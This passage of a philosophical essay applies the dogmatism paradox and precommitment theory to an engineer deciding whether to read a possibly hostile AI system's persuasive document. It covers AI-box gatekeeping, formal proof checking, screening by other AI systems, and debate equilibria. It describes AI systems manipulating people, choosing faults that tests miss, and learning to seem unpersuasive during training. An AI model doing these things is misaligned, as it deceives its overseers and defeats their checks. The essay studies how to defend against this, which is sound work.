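Fantl accepts a conclusion that most philosophers have treated as absurd. The logician Saul Kripke discovered it and presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) reproduces the steps of his argument, which go as follows when the engineer knows, say, that the hospital is on the eastern line:

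1. If the hospital is on the eastern line, any evidence that it isn't is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
2. She knows that it is on the eastern line, and she can see that step 1 is true, so she knows that any evidence against it is misleading.
3. If she accepted such evidence she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, and this is what she most wants to avoid.
4. So she should resolve now not to be influenced by any evidence against it.

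Each step looks innocent, but together they seem to allow anyone who knows something to stop listening to arguments about it for good. The 2016 paper defends this conclusion, comparing the knower to an airport guard who knows that a particular passenger is carrying nothing dangerous. The guard doesn't need to screen that passenger, and if he does so anyway, he is following the rule for its own sake. The difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that guards seldom know this about a passenger they haven't screened.

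Gilbert Harman, who introduced the paradox in print in 1973, gave the standard answer, which is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that would have entitled us to ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates this with a parked car. I know that my car is in the car park, so I know that any evidence to the contrary would be misleading. Then my reliable colleague Doug tells me that he saw a car just like mine being towed away. I can't dismiss his report on the ground that I know where my car is, because once I have heard the report, I no longer know that.

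### How Harman's answer becomes a reason not to look

Harman explains why you shouldn't ignore evidence you already have, but not why you should let yourself get it. Kripke insisted he was talking about a resolution made in advance, and noted that a quick-thinking dogmatist could take steps to avoid ever coming across the evidence. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) gives two examples of such steps: a pill that prevents you from changing your mind and a habit of avoiding everyone who disagrees with you.

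Harman's answer even seems to supply a motive for them. If reading a document can destroy knowledge the engineer wants to keep, she has a reason not to read it.

Carter and Hawthorne, in *Dogmatism & Inquiry*, illustrate this with a bag of three balls. You know that each ball is red or black and that there is at least one of each colour. In fact two are red. You repeatedly draw a ball, look at it and put it back, and after enough mostly red draws you know that two balls are red. If you go on drawing, you might get a long run of black and lose that knowledge. You can't learn anything more about the number of red balls, because you already know it, so if that is all you care about, you apparently *must* stop. By the same reasoning, a traveller who has read in the timetable that her train leaves from platform 2, and who cares about nothing else, must not glance at the departures board. Carter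 and Hawthorne find this conclusion very odd, and they want to avoid it without giving up the idea that inquiry aims at knowledge. Their answer relies on the fact that people can know something without knowing that they know it.

Jessica Brown, in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*, also finds that several of the replies to this argument fail.

Salow's own reply is that the dogmatist can't consistently be confident of something and also worry that a reliable source will contradict it. If you believe Arsenal won last night because you read it in the *Times*, you will also expect the *Guardian* to report a win. If you seriously thought the *Guardian* might report a defeat, you would already be less sure of the result.

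Salow admits that some cases are more awkward. In one, you lift a suitcase, judge that it weighs about 15 kg, and are confident that it weighs less than 18. Somebody offers to tell you whether it weighs more than 17.5. If it does, you will no longer be confident that it weighs less than 18. Salow argues that you still have no reason to turn the offer down for fear of losing a true belief. The answer will change your mind only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg, and in that case your estimate was badly off and you have no good reason to think the belief is true.

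Salow says in a footnote that his solution assumes you believe you will respond rationally to evidence. When you don't believe this, he writes, it "needn't be dogmatic" to ignore or avoid evidence. Good's theorem needs the same assumption. Bob Beddor's argument, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore needs it too, because it relies on the theorem to conclude that it is irrational even to intend to avoid counterevidence.

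Once the engineer drops the assumption, the puzzle largely goes away, but she still has a reason not to look. She can be sure that the hospital is on the eastern line and also expect that a skilled enough persuader would talk her out of it, just as Ulysses expects the Sirens to sway him. Her expectation is based on the persuader's skill and her own weakness. It is not evidence about the hospital, so it gives her no reason to be less sure now. Formal models in which it is rational to turn down free evidence similarly drop one of Good's assumptions.

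She may not even need to know that the persuader is wrong. The encyclopedia describes an auditor who expects to be handed a biased list of facts and ignores it when it arrives, because he has learned how his informant picks the facts. The engineer could treat the sixty pages the same way if she had evidence about how the system chose what to include. Unlike the auditor, though, she knows only that the material might be biased.

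### Doing without AI advice

For these reasons, some people who discuss AI risk online advise against using language models in one's thinking at all. They complain that most proposals for using these systems safely assume at least a little use. They say that help from an AI system may be very valuable, but nobody is obliged to accept it.

Many people who share the abstainers' worry plan to use the models while they are too weak to deceive anyone, and to stop later. The abstainers' answer resembles the argument that grew out of Harman's. Someone with this plan will have to recognise when the models have become dangerous after months or years of relying on them. A model that can mislead her about other things may also be able to convince her that it is still safe to use. So she should decide when to stop while she still trusts her own judgement, and the abstainers decide not to start.

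The advice not to listen is difficult to follow completely. Strict abstainers would have to avoid everyone who talks to the models, and some try to keep away from heavy users. But they also want to convince others of the danger, which requires talking to them. The advice also rules out every honest and correct argument along with the rest, and nobody can estimate in advance how much would be lost.

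Alexander conceded that his own defence has a drawback of this kind. He is glad that most people have it, but also that some never develop it. He thinks the people without it are more likely to become terrorists, followers of Velikovsky or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong and publicise the possibility widely enough that everyone else starts to consider it. If cautious people stop reading what AI systems write, the people who are easiest to convince will be left to work out which of the surprising arguments are correct.

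## The case for hearing but fixing the decision beforehand

Suppose one of the sixty pages mentions a faulty relay, the engineer can send somebody to confirm the fault, and the repair is worth 1 unit. Suppose also that she thinks there is a 50% chance the speaker is honest, and that any strong argument will sway her. If she reads the document and does what it recommends, she expects to gain 1 from the relay and lose 1.5 from the software, for a total of −0.5. If she deletes it, she gets 0. If she reads it, repairs the relay and declines the software whatever else is in the document, she gets +1.

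She would clearly do best to read the arguments and still decline, if she can. She could try to ensure this by fixing her opinion in advance, or by fixing only what she will do.

### A vow about belief

People cannot choose what to believe the way they choose whether to stand up. If someone offered the engineer a fortune to believe by noon that the hospital is on the western line, when she knows it is on the eastern one, she would fail. A vow to keep giving the software a probability of 0.3 would fail for the same reason. If she finds what looks like a good reason on page forty to think better of the software, her estimate will go up, and remembering the vow won't bring it down.

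She can influence her beliefs indirectly, for instance by reminding herself on every page that the writer may be hostile. Experiments would have to show how well people manage this. But if it works, her reason for distrust keeps her estimate steady, and the vow adds nothing.

The philosopher Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, describes a more practical way to listen without being persuaded. She agrees with Fantl that we seldom need to be open-minded towards claims we know to be false, but disagrees that we should often avoid engaging closed-mindedly as well. Her example is a good friend who loses their job, spends months at home on social media and begins to repeat the claims of the QAnon conspiracy theory. McCormick does not intend to adopt these beliefs, but she thinks it important to talk to the friend, starting by trying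 to understand what drew them in. A barrage of facts would probably not help. She treats the belief as something to explain, never as something that might be true, which she thinks makes the listener less likely to lose knowledge.

This requires only control over what one pays attention to, not direct power over belief. The engineer could read the document as evidence of what the AI system is trying to get her to do, noting which points it argues most forcefully. But McCormick is writing about claims the listener knows to be false, and the engineer doesn't know that the software is unsound. The QAnon friend also isn't an especially able persuader. And the engineer can't read the whole document this way, because to use the page about the relay she has to ask whether it is true.

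Fantl finds closed-minded listening insincere because it tends to change people's minds only if they think the listener is more open than she is. McCormick answers that keeping quiet about one's attitude need not be deceit. She borrows an example from Rae Langton. If I bake a cake with a friend because she is a better cook, I use her skill, but she can share my aim, which she couldn't do if I secretly wanted the cake to seduce her boyfriend. McCormick thinks her QAnon friend could share the aim of regaining their own autonomy. In his reply, Fantl still stresses how hard it is to help people change their minds while showing them that you regard them with this detachment.

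The engineer can avoid the dispute because she isn't trying to change the system's mind and can tell it that its arguments won't change her decision. Fantl's complaint fits the AI system better, if it argues patiently with her and appears open to her replies but has no intention of being persuaded by them.

### A vow about action

In online discussions of the AI-box role-play, one would-be gatekeeper planned to answer every offer by saying that it might well be so, but that he would not let the AI out either way. He expected two boring hours. He can type this reply whatever he comes to believe, even if the AI half convinces him, because he has more control over what he types than over his opinion.

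Another participant said that if a real AI made a plausible case, he would tell it that he wanted to sleep on it and ask some other sensible people, which the rules of the role-play don't allow. This commits him to a procedure but not to an answer. A good argument from an honest system can still succeed, but it takes longer and has to convince more than one person.

Either vow has to cover more than the most obvious concession. One gatekeeper stalled his opponent for over two hours by behaving like a bureaucracy, and the AI stayed in its box, but he had let it release nanobots into the atmosphere. If the engineer vows only not to hand over the switching, she may still agree to a trial at one substation or recommend the software to a neighbouring company.

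### The toxin puzzle

You may be able to do something later and still be unable to resolve now to do it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. Once the money is in your account, you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

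Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink. If you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, you don't intend to drink.

You could get round this by promising to drink the toxin to someone who would never release you, or by signing a contract to give away everything you own if you don't, but Kavka's billionaire forbids such arrangements. A promise to yourself would help only if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe.

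A vow about action therefore only partly escapes the objection to vows about belief. The engineer can control what she does on Friday, and she can make arrangements today that will affect it. But she can't simply decide to have a firm intention. Suppose she resolves on Monday to decline the software, but expects the document to convince her by Friday that adopting it is worth +2.6. If she thinks she will then adopt it, she can only hope on Monday that she will decline.

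The engineer's case is easier than Kavka's in one respect. When the afternoon comes, the person with the vial is right that drinking achieves nothing. The engineer made her rule because the writer might be hostile, which is as true on Friday as it was on Monday, though she has to remember this reason and give it the same weight. Someone could therefore think it foolish to drink the toxin but sensible to keep the rule.

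### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Theorists of choice over time disagree about what a rational person should do with a plan she expects to want to abandon. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want at each later stage and rules out any plan she wouldn't carry through. The engineer would most like to read the document and decline the software. If she is sophisticated and expects to adopt the software after reading, she rules out that plan and deletes the file. She gets 0, which is better than the −0.5 from reading and adopting but worse than the +1 from reading and declining.

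A *resolute* chooser reads the document and declines, because that was the best plan when she made it. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains. They think being rational means deliberating in whatever way best serves one's concerns, which sometimes means passing over the act that looks best at the moment. They accept that a person who did well to plan to drink the toxin should then drink it. Many philosophers think this conclusion counts against the theory, even though they agree that it is rational to stick to a plan when facing ordinary temptation.

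Michael Bratman's version is more cautious. He thinks there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and that one should consider how one will see the matter when the plan is finished. This suits a person saving for retirement, who will later be glad she didn't spend the money, but it gives the engineer less protection. An AI system trying to get her to break her rule will argue that there is a problem with it. She may also never be glad she kept it, since she could spend the rest of her career thinking she turned down the cure for blackouts.

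Resolute choice gets the better result in theory, but it relies on the engineer's judgement after she has read the document, which a skilled persuader would be trying to influence. Sophisticated choice relies on a forecast she makes beforehand. But the sophisticated chooser doesn't have to delete the file. She can look for an arrangement that will make her decline, which with these figures is worth up to 1 unit to her. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, says he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he doesn't want to watch the late film but knows he will want to when the time comes.

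### Ways of binding, from most will to least

| Way of binding | What the engineer does before reading | What it asks of her afterwards | How a persuader could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private resolve | Tells herself that she will decline | To act against her new opinion with nobody watching | Convince her that the resolve was a mistake |
| Public promise | Tells the board that she will decline | To act against her new opinion or lose face | Convince her that the promise doesn't cover this case |
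| Compulsory delay | Gets a rule that nobody may install new switching software for thirty days | Nothing for thirty days, then as much as a private resolve | Give her reasons that still look good after thirty days |
| Second person's consent | Gives a colleague a veto | Not to work on the colleague | Persuade the colleague too |
| Giving up the power to act | Has the board transfer the decision to somebody else | Nothing | Find whoever now has the power |

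Private resolve offers some protection. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, notes that more people succeed in giving up a bad habit at New Year than on April Fool's Day, though relapses are also common in January. For the engineer, private resolve is the weakest protection, because the persuader has been talking to the same person who must enforce the rule.

A promise to the board makes it harder for the engineer to change her mind, and it works best if the board can see whether she has kept it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, his book on bargaining, Schelling (1980) points out that people can stake their reputation on a promise only when others know both what they promised and what they did. He also describes how to talk an opponent out of a commitment, either by showing him that he was never committed or by making the terms so unclear that nobody can tell what would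 count as keeping it. An AI system that argues better than any human should be good at this. If the engineer has promised to reject "unsafe" software, the AI system only needs to convince her that the software it recommends is safe. A promise to install no software that an AI system has recommended leaves less room for such arguments.

Delay helps most with states of mind that pass. Schelling's lecture on self-command lists several, including anger, infatuation and absorption in a puzzle, and he says that a simple interruption will sometimes rescue someone who is absorbed. Thirty days will probably help if the document works by alarming the engineer, but if it contains a subtle mistake that she can't see, the delay will help only if somebody else notices it.

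Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* lists giving someone else a veto among its familiar tricks, with people surrendering authority to a trustworthy friend who polices their calories or cigarettes. The engineer gains less from a colleague's veto if the same things would convince them both. Suppose there is no relay and the document has a one-in-two chance of swaying the engineer. Her average loss from reading is 0.75 instead of 1.5. If the document also has a one-in-two chance of swaying her colleague, independently of her, requiring his consent halves the loss to about 0.38. If whatever convinces her also convinces him, the loss stays at 0.75. So a colleague with different training who hasn't read the document is a better choice than a friend at the next desk who has.

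If the engineer asks her colleague on Monday not to give way, and on Friday releases him from his promise, he has to decide which instruction to follow, as Ulysses' shipmates did. Schelling's lecture opens with Captain Ahab, in an early film of *Moby Dick*, begging three sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterise the stump of his leg. The sailors hold him down, and he later shows no sign of resenting it. Schelling thinks most familiar cases are this easy, and that we usually owe our loyalty to the earlier self who asked for help, because we will have to explain ourselves to him when he is sober.

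The engineer may never become sober in this sense, in which case nobody will be able to confirm that the colleague was right to refuse. Schelling also admits he is not an impartial judge of whether people should get up in the morning, because he writes only when he is awake. The engineer was not impartial on Monday either. She hadn't read the document, and if it was honest and correct, she knew less then than she did after reading it.

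Giving up the power to act avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to decide on Friday whom to believe. Schelling's everyday examples include a bank vault with a time lock and some trucks with a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock system. In another, a police officer with numbered, unerasable tickets writes down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, so the driver's threats can't achieve anything.

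Such arrangements also discourage attempts to influence the decision. A voter who must vote in secret can't prove how he voted, so it is pointless to threaten him or buy his vote. If an AI system knows that the engineer has no authority over the switching, it has no reason to manipulate her about it, though it may look for the person who does. A private resolution doesn't discourage the system in this way, because the system can't see it or has no reason to believe it.

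### Cutting the line after listening

Schelling also discusses cutting off one's own communications. A bargainer whom others know to be out of reach may have the advantage, because nobody can talk him out of his position. When a husband and wife argue over the telephone about where to meet for dinner, the wife wins if she says where she is going and hangs up. People have preserved the status quo by turning off a hearing aid, and a kidnapper who can't reach the victim's family can't expect a ransom.

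Most of these people refuse to hear anything, but the engineer could use the same method after listening. She would set her rule, read the document once, and close the channel before making her decision. The system could not answer her doubts, suggest an exception or try a new argument after the previous one failed. This limits the number of attempts, which matters because the system never gets tired.

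She could also limit the subject. Schelling describes tariff negotiators whose instructions allow them to discuss only cheese and cars, so that nobody can threaten them with a change in some other tariff. The engineer could discuss relays, weather and maintenance with the system under a rule that neither of them may bring up who controls the switching. The system could still use the discussion of relays to influence her views on who should control the switching.

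Schelling himself limits his advice to people who gain by standing firm. When both sides need to find an arrangement that benefits them both, a player can't sensibly turn off his hearing aid if doing so makes cooperation impossible. If the system is honest and the company needs its help, the engineer loses by hanging up, and she may lose most when there is most to discuss.

### When the speaker is honest and the matter is urgent

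A rule that protects against a hostile speaker also applies to an honest one. If the engineer becomes certain that the speaker is honest but flatly refuses to act on its advice, she loses the +1.0 she could expect from following it. In an emergency she could lose much more. Suppose a storm brings down two lines and an honest system warns that a third will overload within ten minutes unless the company cuts off one district. A rule that requires a night's sleep and a second signature would then have the same effect as ignoring the warning.

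Defenders of binding rules can reply that the engineer may write exceptions beforehand, while she still trusts her own judgement. Schelling warns that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, and advises people to leave as little room for discretion as possible and to tie the commitment to things that others can see. "Except in an emergency" is a bad exception, because a hostile system would claim that there was an emergency. A safer exception would let the operator on duty follow the system's advice about a line for one hour if the company's own meters show that line above a stated load. The system couldn't change the meter reading by arguing (though it might if it had access to the meters), and the exception allows one reversible act and no transfer of control.

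Because nobody can foresee every case, some honest warnings will fall just outside the exceptions, and the engineer will reject them knowing what they say. If she revises the rule on the day a warning arrives, it no longer constrains her. She could instead make revisions take effect only after a fixed delay and with the agreement of people who haven't read the document. That would let her learn from such cases without giving the system a way to get the rule repealed by persuading her, though the revision would come too late for the storm that prompted it.

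## The case for hearing only what can be checked

The engineer can act on the page about the faulty relay without trusting the AI system, because somebody can inspect the relay. The fourth position turns this into a general policy. The persuader may say anything, but the listener accepts only what passes a check and gives the rest no weight, however convincing. She doesn't have to estimate how often the speaker lies. She still needs something to hold her to the policy, but a rule against installing untested software is easier to enforce than a promise to resist good arguments, because her colleagues can see whether the test took place.

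### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose somebody wants to know whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Without help, she can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and she will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If a stranger tells her that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she needs only one multiplication to confirm it. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. For a forty-digit number with two twenty-digit factors, the possible divisors run up to about 10²⁰, but a person could multiply the factors on paper in about an hour. Faster methods of finding the factors exist, but they still take far more work than multiplying.

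A hostile speaker can write sixty impressive pages for unsound software as easily as for sound software, which is why the pages had a likelihood ratio of 1. But it can't supply two factors greater than 1 of a prime number, because there aren't any. If the engineer multiplies the two factors it supplies and gets the number, she should be certain that the number isn't prime, whatever the probability *h* that the speaker is honest.

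The method works even if finding answers is easier than people think. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed it was true, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A faster way of finding answers would help honest and hostile speakers alike, but it wouldn't make a wrong answer pass the test.

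Most checks are weaker than multiplication. Suppose the company has a simulated grid that passes all sound software and catches 95% of the faults that programmers make by accident. If any fault were accidental, a pass would raise the engineer's probability that the software is sound from 0.30 to about 0.90. But a hostile speaker that knows how the simulation works can choose a fault that the simulation will miss, such as one that appears only in the second year of use. If the speaker can always do this, a pass again has a likelihood ratio of 1. A check on such a speaker has to be hard to fool on purpose, and a high catch rate for accidental faults doesn't show that it is.

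### Proofs that a program reads

Mathematics has the best checks of this kind. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. The idea is to remove expertise and persuasion from the process. Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The reader must also check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing steps.

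In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines receiving a letter in unfamiliar handwriting from Erode, a city in southern India, that claims to contain a proof. Reading it line by line would take her hours. If the sender had written the proof in a suitable computer syntax, a program could check the logic for her, and it would not matter whether the sender was a genius, a crank or a hostile machine. She could read only the claim and leave the proof to the program, so nothing in the proof could flatter or alarm her.

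This now works for very long arguments. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic, another AI company, used many AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages and which no human had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

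### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors.

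Readers could therefore accept the formally proved theorems without trusting OpenAI or its model, but for the others they had to trust somebody or check the proofs themselves. Quanta Magazine says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42% of the main results, taken from OpenAI's repository.

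A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. It withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

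The alternative to a formal check is expert reading, which is slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that no program has checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him, and he would have lost real mathematics if they are correct.

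### When the proof is valid and the claim is the wrong one

A program can check whether a claim follows from its assumptions, but not whether it is the claim the reader cares about or whether the accompanying explanation is right.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Somebody who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might think that the original argument was sound.

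Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't matter to a reader who wants only the theorem, but a reader who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that the Lean code has checked it.

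A more serious problem arises when the claim checked differs from the claim announced. In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and there is a million-dollar prize for a problem about its mathematical foundations. Five physicists examined the proof and write in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang-Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did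 this without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

The mathematician Peter Woit still objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official statement of the prize problem requires a proof to establish certain properties of the limiting theory as well as its existence. He thinks OpenAI's proof doesn't meet this requirement. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official statement, is one of the five physicists. Running the checker again can't resolve Woit's objection, because it is about what the theorem means.

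The engineer would face the same problem if the AI system sent a formal proof that its software never overloads a line. The proof would be about a mathematical model of the grid, so if the model assumed that every meter reads correctly, the theorem could be true and the real lines could still burn out. She should therefore write the claim herself, or ask someone she trusts to write it, before she accepts a proof of it. With a formal proof she doesn't have to judge the argument, but someone still needs the expertise to judge the claim.

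Checks also don't reveal what a hostile speaker leaves out. The AI system might send twenty valid proofs of the software's merits and none about the feature that lets outsiders log in, and the engineer would have to think to ask about that feature herself.

### Questions with no cheap check

Many of the arguments that matter most have no equivalent of multiplication:

- **Forecasts.** The engineer can check a prediction about next winter's demand by waiting until spring, but she has to buy equipment in the autumn. She can score the system on short-term predictions, though a patient hostile system would get those right.
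- **Strategy.** A plan for dealing with a rival company depends on what the rival does in reply. The company can try it only once, and a good result may be luck.
- **Ethics.** A program can check that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, which may expose a hidden assumption or a contradiction. But no program can check the premises, and the disagreement is usually about them.
- **Trust in the speaker.** A formal proof that the system is honest would need a formal definition of honesty, and nobody has one that others accept.

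On such questions, a strict version of the policy leaves the engineer with whatever she believed before. This may be a heavy loss, depending on what an honest system would have told her.

The difficulty remains even if the AI has good motives, as the earlier case of an AI system trained on philosophers' grades suggests. Suppose that before training, the philosophers approve 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which makes it weak evidence of soundness. If the developer trains the system until they approve nearly everything it writes, sound or not, the ratio falls to about 1 and their approval is almost no evidence. The system may then argue very well for a mistaken ethical theory that it sincerely believes. Some people who worry about AI fear that humanity would adopt such a theory and never recover from it, even if it had solved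 the problem of hostile AI.

The goal is a system that is much better at being right than at convincing people of what is wrong. One suggestion is to train it on questions with provable answers and penalise it whenever its argument persuades people of a provably false answer. The hope is that it would learn a general reluctance to argue well for falsehoods and carry this over to ethics. The person who made the suggestion doubts that it would work and isn't sure that it would reduce the risk. The system might learn only to seem unpersuasive during training.

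### Messages that other systems screen first

When the engineer can't check an argument, she could have another AI system read it first and tell her what effect the sender probably intends. It might report that the document will make her want to hand over the switching, mostly through an account of last winter's blackout that leaves out its cause. She could then skip that account or read it with the omission in mind. Supporters would add deposits or legal liability, so that senders lose something when a message turns out to be manipulative.

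Supporters argue that if a manipulator can predict that a message will lead someone into a mistake, an equally capable defender can predict it too. This argument depends on the defender being as capable as the manipulator. The engineer also has to trust the defender, and relying on it is an improvement only if she has better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the first system.

A long conversation about what is right poses a harder problem. The attacker could think of several natural replies each time and send whichever moves the defender furthest towards its conclusion. The defender would see only remarks that an honest person might have made. Supporters answer that the defender would eventually notice the remarks pushing in one direction, but good reasons also do that. To tell manipulation from good reasons, the defender needs some idea of where an honest discussion would have led,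 and in ethics that is what the discussion is meant to settle.

Screening could also make it harder for people to change their minds. If filters treat unusual opinions as a sign of AI influence, they may all block a new moral view that someone reached by thinking it through.

### A second speaker who gains by opposing the first

The company could instead reward another AI system for attacking the document, much as each side in a lawsuit hires its own expert. The critic would have a reason to find the omitted objections, and the engineer would have to judge only the points on which the two disagree. Mill's defence of discussion relied on other speakers to correct a misleading one, and the critic would fill that role. But the critic also gains by winning, whether or not it is right.

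*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models how such speakers would behave. The speakers know the right answer and the listener doesn't. She is "swayed", meaning that she treats each piece of evidence as if nobody had selected it, and the speakers can always find more evidence for either side. Each piece multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by about 2.7, or slightly more or less if that answer is true. One piece in favour of the software would therefore raise the engineer's probability that it is sound from 0.30 to about 0.54, whether or not it is.

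Each speaker mainly wants the listener to choose its answer, and also has a slight preference about whether she ends up right. The speakers commit to answers one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones chose. If they all agree, she has to accept their answer. Otherwise they present evidence for a fixed number of rounds, and then she chooses between the answers. If several speakers backed the answer she chooses, she rewards one of them at random. Sornwanee assumes that they play a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, meaning that every speaker makes its best choice at each point and expects later speakers to do the same.

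With only two possible answers, the result can depend on whether the number of speakers is even or odd. Suppose that truth is slightly easier to argue for than falsehood, but that the speakers would slightly prefer the listener to be wrong. When two speakers disagree, the true answer wins after enough rounds. The second speaker therefore argues for the truth whatever the first does. The first can foresee this, so both tell the truth.

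With three speakers, the answer that two of them back wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides, and it picks the false answer because it wants the listener to be wrong. The second speaker therefore does best by backing the false answer, and so does the first. All three give the same false answer without colluding, so the listener can't take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

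Sornwanee's proofs imply that an even number of speakers protects the listener when the truth is easier to argue for, and an odd number protects her when the speakers want her to be right. The engineer is looking for a second speaker because she doesn't know what the first one wants, so she should choose an even number. If the true side gains about 10% on the false side in each round, two opposed speakers need nine rounds to convince her that sound software is sound, starting from a probability of 0.30. If the false side has that advantage instead, nine rounds are enough to convince her that unsound software is sound.

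The theorems assume that there are only two answers, that the speakers care only slightly whether the listener is right, and that the listener never allows for how they chose their evidence. Real strategic questions usually have more than two answers, and a calibrated listener would do better than the one in the model. Even within the model, the engineer would have to know whether the truth is easier to argue for on her question. For a software fault it may well be, since the critic can point to the line of code. In ethics nobody knows, and a developer who trains both speakers to win human approval may remove any advantage the truth had.

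## When free evidence can leave a listener worse off

Decision theorists have found several ways in which the assumptions of Good's theorem can fail, and some of these failures have little to do with hostile speakers.

### A listener who doubts her own future judgement

Sven Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* drops the assumption that the listener is certain she will update correctly, which here means *conditionalising*. After learning something, a listener who conditionalises gives each claim the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that she would learn that thing.

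Neth's listener may never make a mistake in her life, and all that changes is that she gives some probability to making one.

Neth thinks a rational person should give some probability to failing to conditionalise. Whether you will conditionalise next week is a fact about your brain, and you might have a stroke before then. Psychologists have also documented many ways people update badly, and you have no good reason to think yourself an exception. Besides, someone who gives a possibility zero probability and then conditionalises will keep it at zero whatever she learns. She would stay certain of her good judgement even after learning that she had taken a drug that impairs it.

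A defender of Good might object that rational people plan to update correctly. Neth agrees, but says they can still doubt that they will, just as you can plan to run a ten-kilometre race and think you might not finish.

His first example is about Ann, who knows that somebody will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. At even odds a bet is worth −$0.50 on average, so she declines. Before she decides, she can find out for free how the first toss landed. The first toss has no bearing on the second, but Ann thinks there is a small probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, see heads, and become 90% confident of tails. She would then value a bet on tails at +$0.70 and take it. By her current estimate, learning the result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, while not learning it is worth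 0.

Because the first toss was irrelevant, learning about it couldn't have helped Ann. In the second example it can. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after one head Ann should give another head a probability of 2/3. She can make a mild bet that wins or loses $1, or a wild one that wins $2 or loses $10. Without looking she expects 0. If she looks and updates correctly, she makes the mild bet, worth +1/3. If she overreacts and becomes about 90% confident, she makes the wild bet, which by her present lights is worth −2. (At exactly 90%, the figure Neth uses, the two bets tie at 0.80, so the example needs her to be slightly surer than that.) Looking is worth

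$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon$$

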